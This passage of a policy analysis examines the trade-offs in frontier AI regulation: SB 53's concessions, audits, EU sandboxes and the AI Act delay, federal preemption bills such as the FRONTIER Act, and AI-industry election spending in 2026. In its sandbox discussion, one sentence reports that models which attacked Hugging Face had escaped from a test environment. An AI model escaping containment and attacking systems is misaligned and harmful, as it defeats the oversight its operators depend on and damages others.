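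Companies that operate in many jurisdictions also dislike filing the same information several times. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer then tells the office that it will follow the federal rule, and failing to do so also violates California law. This is a good arrangement, but the federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send their reports to California. Requiring them to send the state a copy would fix that.

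A later start date gives companies and auditors time to prepare. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between signing its law and starting audits. A delay makes sense where few auditors exist, but a developer can release several unaudited models in that time.

Public money can reduce opposition without weakening a duty. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Senator Wiener presented SB 53 as industrial policy as well as a transparency law. The industrial policy is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for research, which responds to the complaint that only rich companies can afford computing power. The law requires a 14-member group to design CalCompute by January 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money. Even with that funding, CalCompute wouldn't cover anyone's compliance costs.

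A direct subsidy could reduce opposition. If a state paid for a $2 million annual audit at each of five smaller frontier developers, it would spend $10 million a year. It could also choose the auditors, who would then have less reason to please the companies they examined. But taxpayers would be paying to check private companies that may have raised billions from investors.

Legal protection for companies that comply addresses their fear of being punished for an honest mistake, which was a large part of the argument over SB 1047's perjury clause. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exemption makes it harder for the state to punish carelessness, though it can still punish lies.

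A broader protection would give up much more. If passing an audit barred victims from suing the developer, companies might be eager for audits, but a person harmed by a model that had passed could get no compensation. The public would also lose one of the ways it finds out what went wrong, because lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents.

The EU's AI Act offers trial periods in "regulatory sandboxes", where a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. If the company follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities don't fine it for breaking the Act, though it still has to compensate anyone it harms. A sandbox might have helped PerceptIn, the self-driving vehicle start-up that spent 400 days answering one city's questions.

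A sandbox works better for a delivery robot, which a regulator can confine to a few streets, than for a frontier model, which is harder to contain. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had escaped from a test environment. Supervising each trial also takes a lot of officials' time.

### Did Europe's delay improve compliance?

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. The amending law, called the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, six days before most of those duties were due to start. It delayed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027, or by a year to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The systemic-risk duties on large general-purpose models stayed in place.

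The European Commission had a reasonable case for waiting, because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. A company that builds its record-keeping before the standards exist may have to rebuild it.

Delay alone saves a company little. CEPS estimated that setting up a quality management system costs up to €330,000. At 5% interest, putting off that expense for 16 months saves about €22,000. So a company that lobbies hard for a delay probably hopes for something more, such as clearer standards or a weaker rule.

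Nobody knows yet whether the extra time has improved compliance, because the duties haven't started. The delay will have been useful if the standards arrive early enough for companies to do the work properly the first time, but it will only have postponed the problem if companies ask for another extension in the autumn of 2027. Meanwhile, people turned down by hiring software have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

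The EU also set a bad example by changing the date six days before the deadline, which rewarded only the companies that had not prepared. It would have done better to announce in advance that each month's delay in the standards would move the deadline by a month. Companies could then have kept preparing without worrying that a last-minute extension would favor unprepared competitors.

### What companies would gain from one national rule

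Preemption is the biggest concession companies want from Congress. They would accept federal duties if states lost the power to impose their own on the same subject.

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said in a December 2026 debate that differing state laws are especially costly for small businesses and could lead some services to leave a state. He also pointed to laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data companies need to do them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption for its own sake.

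CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, so it depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. He also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but few of them concern how frontier developers monitor their models.

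For a frontier developer, the patchwork of monitoring laws is mainly three similar laws, in California, New York and Illinois. If each state required a separate report as expensive as the 2024 federal one, a single national report would save a developer about $134,000 a year, which is trivial for such a company. Developers would benefit more from the part of the bargain that stops other states from going further, for example by requiring approval before release.

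States would give up the ability to act quickly. They passed frontier AI laws while Congress was still debating drafts, and Illinois added audits after seeing what California had left out. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, said in the same debate that a three-year freeze would stop states from responding to new risks. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of removing them.

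### How the proposed bargain narrowed

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | State AI laws, for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build any AI model before deployment, for three years | 203 state lawmakers objected |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Several critics of the draft softened |
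| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Obernolte hadn't agreed to it by the end of November |

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan later turned the draft Great American AI Act into the FRONTIER Act and other bills. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) cites a law firm's view that the draft made preemption narrow and temporary to avoid the disputes that had sunk earlier bills.

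The draft still drew objections. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The state lawmakers, from 42 states, predicted in their letter that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

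The critics had found a real flaw in the draft. Its preemption covered the development of any AI model, but its federal safety duties applied only to frontier developers. A state could therefore have lost the power to regulate how a small company trains a model to design viruses, with no federal safety duty to replace the state's rule.

The FRONTIER Act largely fixed this by limiting preemption to three subjects that the bill itself regulates. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, protect children, set conditions for their own AI purchases and enforce general laws such as fraud laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the earlier draft "net-negative as written", but described the FRONTIER Act as the best AI safety bill yet introduced. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, quotes both remarks as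 evidence that the rewrite worked.

Industry groups showed less enthusiasm. CCIA wasn't among the nine organisations whose praise for the bill Trahan's office published. Each state power that the sponsors restored to satisfy the critics made the bill less valuable to companies.

Trahan's November revision goes further with "floor preemption", which sets a federal minimum and lets states keep stricter laws. This takes away most of what the companies were bargaining for. It also leaves courts to decide which law is stricter, and they would have to compare the laws clause by clause. For example, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter than California's usual 15 days but looser than its 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

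A compromise may still be necessary. Lau and colleagues say Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. They also cite a report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a bill that President Trump opposed would need a lot of Republican support.

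### If a court strikes down the federal duties

The FRONTIER Act would make companies publish information about the risks of their models. A developer could argue in court that this violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. If a court agreed and struck down the reporting duties, the rest of the Act would probably stay in force, because courts usually remove only the invalid part of a law.

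Companies could then keep the protection of the preemption clause without the duties that justified it. California couldn't require a new risk report, because federal law would reserve that subject, and the federal government couldn't require one either. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act has no clause to prevent this.

Congress could add a sentence ending preemption on any subject where a court blocks the matching federal duty. Floor preemption, which allows stricter state rules, would also reduce the gap left by a blocked duty, depending on its wording, since almost any state rule protects people more than no rule. A three-year limit on preemption, like the one in the Great American AI Act draft, would at least keep the gap from becoming permanent.

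The Trump administration has also tried to restrict state laws without offering a federal duty in exchange. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the Commission has no power to do this.

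In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one based on notices, before the courts had decided a challenge to the original by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The more a company expects legal challenges to weaken state laws, the less reason it has to accept federal audits in exchange for preemption.

### Opponents whom concessions don't satisfy

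Fiefia's own bill in Utah, HB 286, shows that a light design can achieve little against determined opposition. Like SB 53, it set a 10^26 threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. It required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection and, for popular chatbots, a child protection plan.

A House committee in Utah approved the bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate. No amendment to its deadlines or thresholds could have met the White House's objection. Fiefia, who wrote the bill, plans to try again. He has since beaten a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so writing the bill evidently didn't turn most primary voters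 against him.

Opponents can also target legislators in elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is another major donor.

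Leading the Future's biggest fight was over New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote the act, when he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026.

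The compliance cost of the RAISE Act can't explain that much spending. At $67,000 per company per year, $8.1 million would pay for 15 companies to file reports like those in the 2024 federal proposal for about eight years. The act was also already law, and defeating Bores wouldn't repeal it. Leading the Future more likely wanted to discourage other politicians from writing similar laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of technology companies, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

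Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Stan's figures for the two networks total about $23 million, slightly more than the $21.3 million that *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in federal election records, but both sources show that the side that wanted stricter rules spent more.

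UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries. The network then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on its largest competitive race, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where their candidate, Graham, lost. The network started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

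Some of the money is hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The results suggest the industry's spending bought it little protection in 2026. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, and in October OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But many Republicans lost that November for reasons unrelated to AI, and election results can't show how many legislators quietly dropped a bill after seeing what happened to Bores. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

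The network's donors don't all reject regulation. OpenAI itself wants mandatory national rules, and the network officially favours a national framework. These opponents might accept a federal law that overrode state laws, so a state legislature can't satisfy them by making its own bill less strict.

### Rules that suit companies too well

Opponents can also drop their objections to a bill because it no longer requires much of them. SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A large developer only has to follow its own safety plan, so it has a reason to make the plan vaguer.

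The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations would address this for the largest developers. King argues that they would compete to be fast, competent and cheap, and that the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of any that did shoddy work. But each developer would choose its own verifier, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to pick the more lenient of two that charged the same price. Letting the department assign verifiers would remove that temptation, but also some of the competition King wants.

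Publishing comments helps outsiders see who would benefit from a change. CCIA and SIIA commented publicly on the 2024 reporting rule, so anyone could see that the counting method they recommended would have let some developers report less. Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a draft before introducing a bill, and objections to preemption improved the text.

The official analysis of SB 53 is a partial example, because it lists the 13 concessions but not who asked for each one or why. A committee's staff could add that information in perhaps a day. Voters could then tell a change that protected start-ups from one that mainly helped a company with billions in revenue.

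Review dates allow legislators to correct a concession that turns out badly. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, which should discourage definitions that only the company can check. However, the department can only advise, whereas the earlier plan that this review replaced would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The required review also omits the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which most needs another look.

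An expiry date is a riskier safeguard. The Great American AI Act draft would have ended its federal reporting and audit duties after three years, along with its preemption of state laws. This would have forced Congress to look at the evidence, but it would also have let opponents end the duties by blocking a renewal vote. If the duties had no expiry date, opponents would have to win a vote to remove them.
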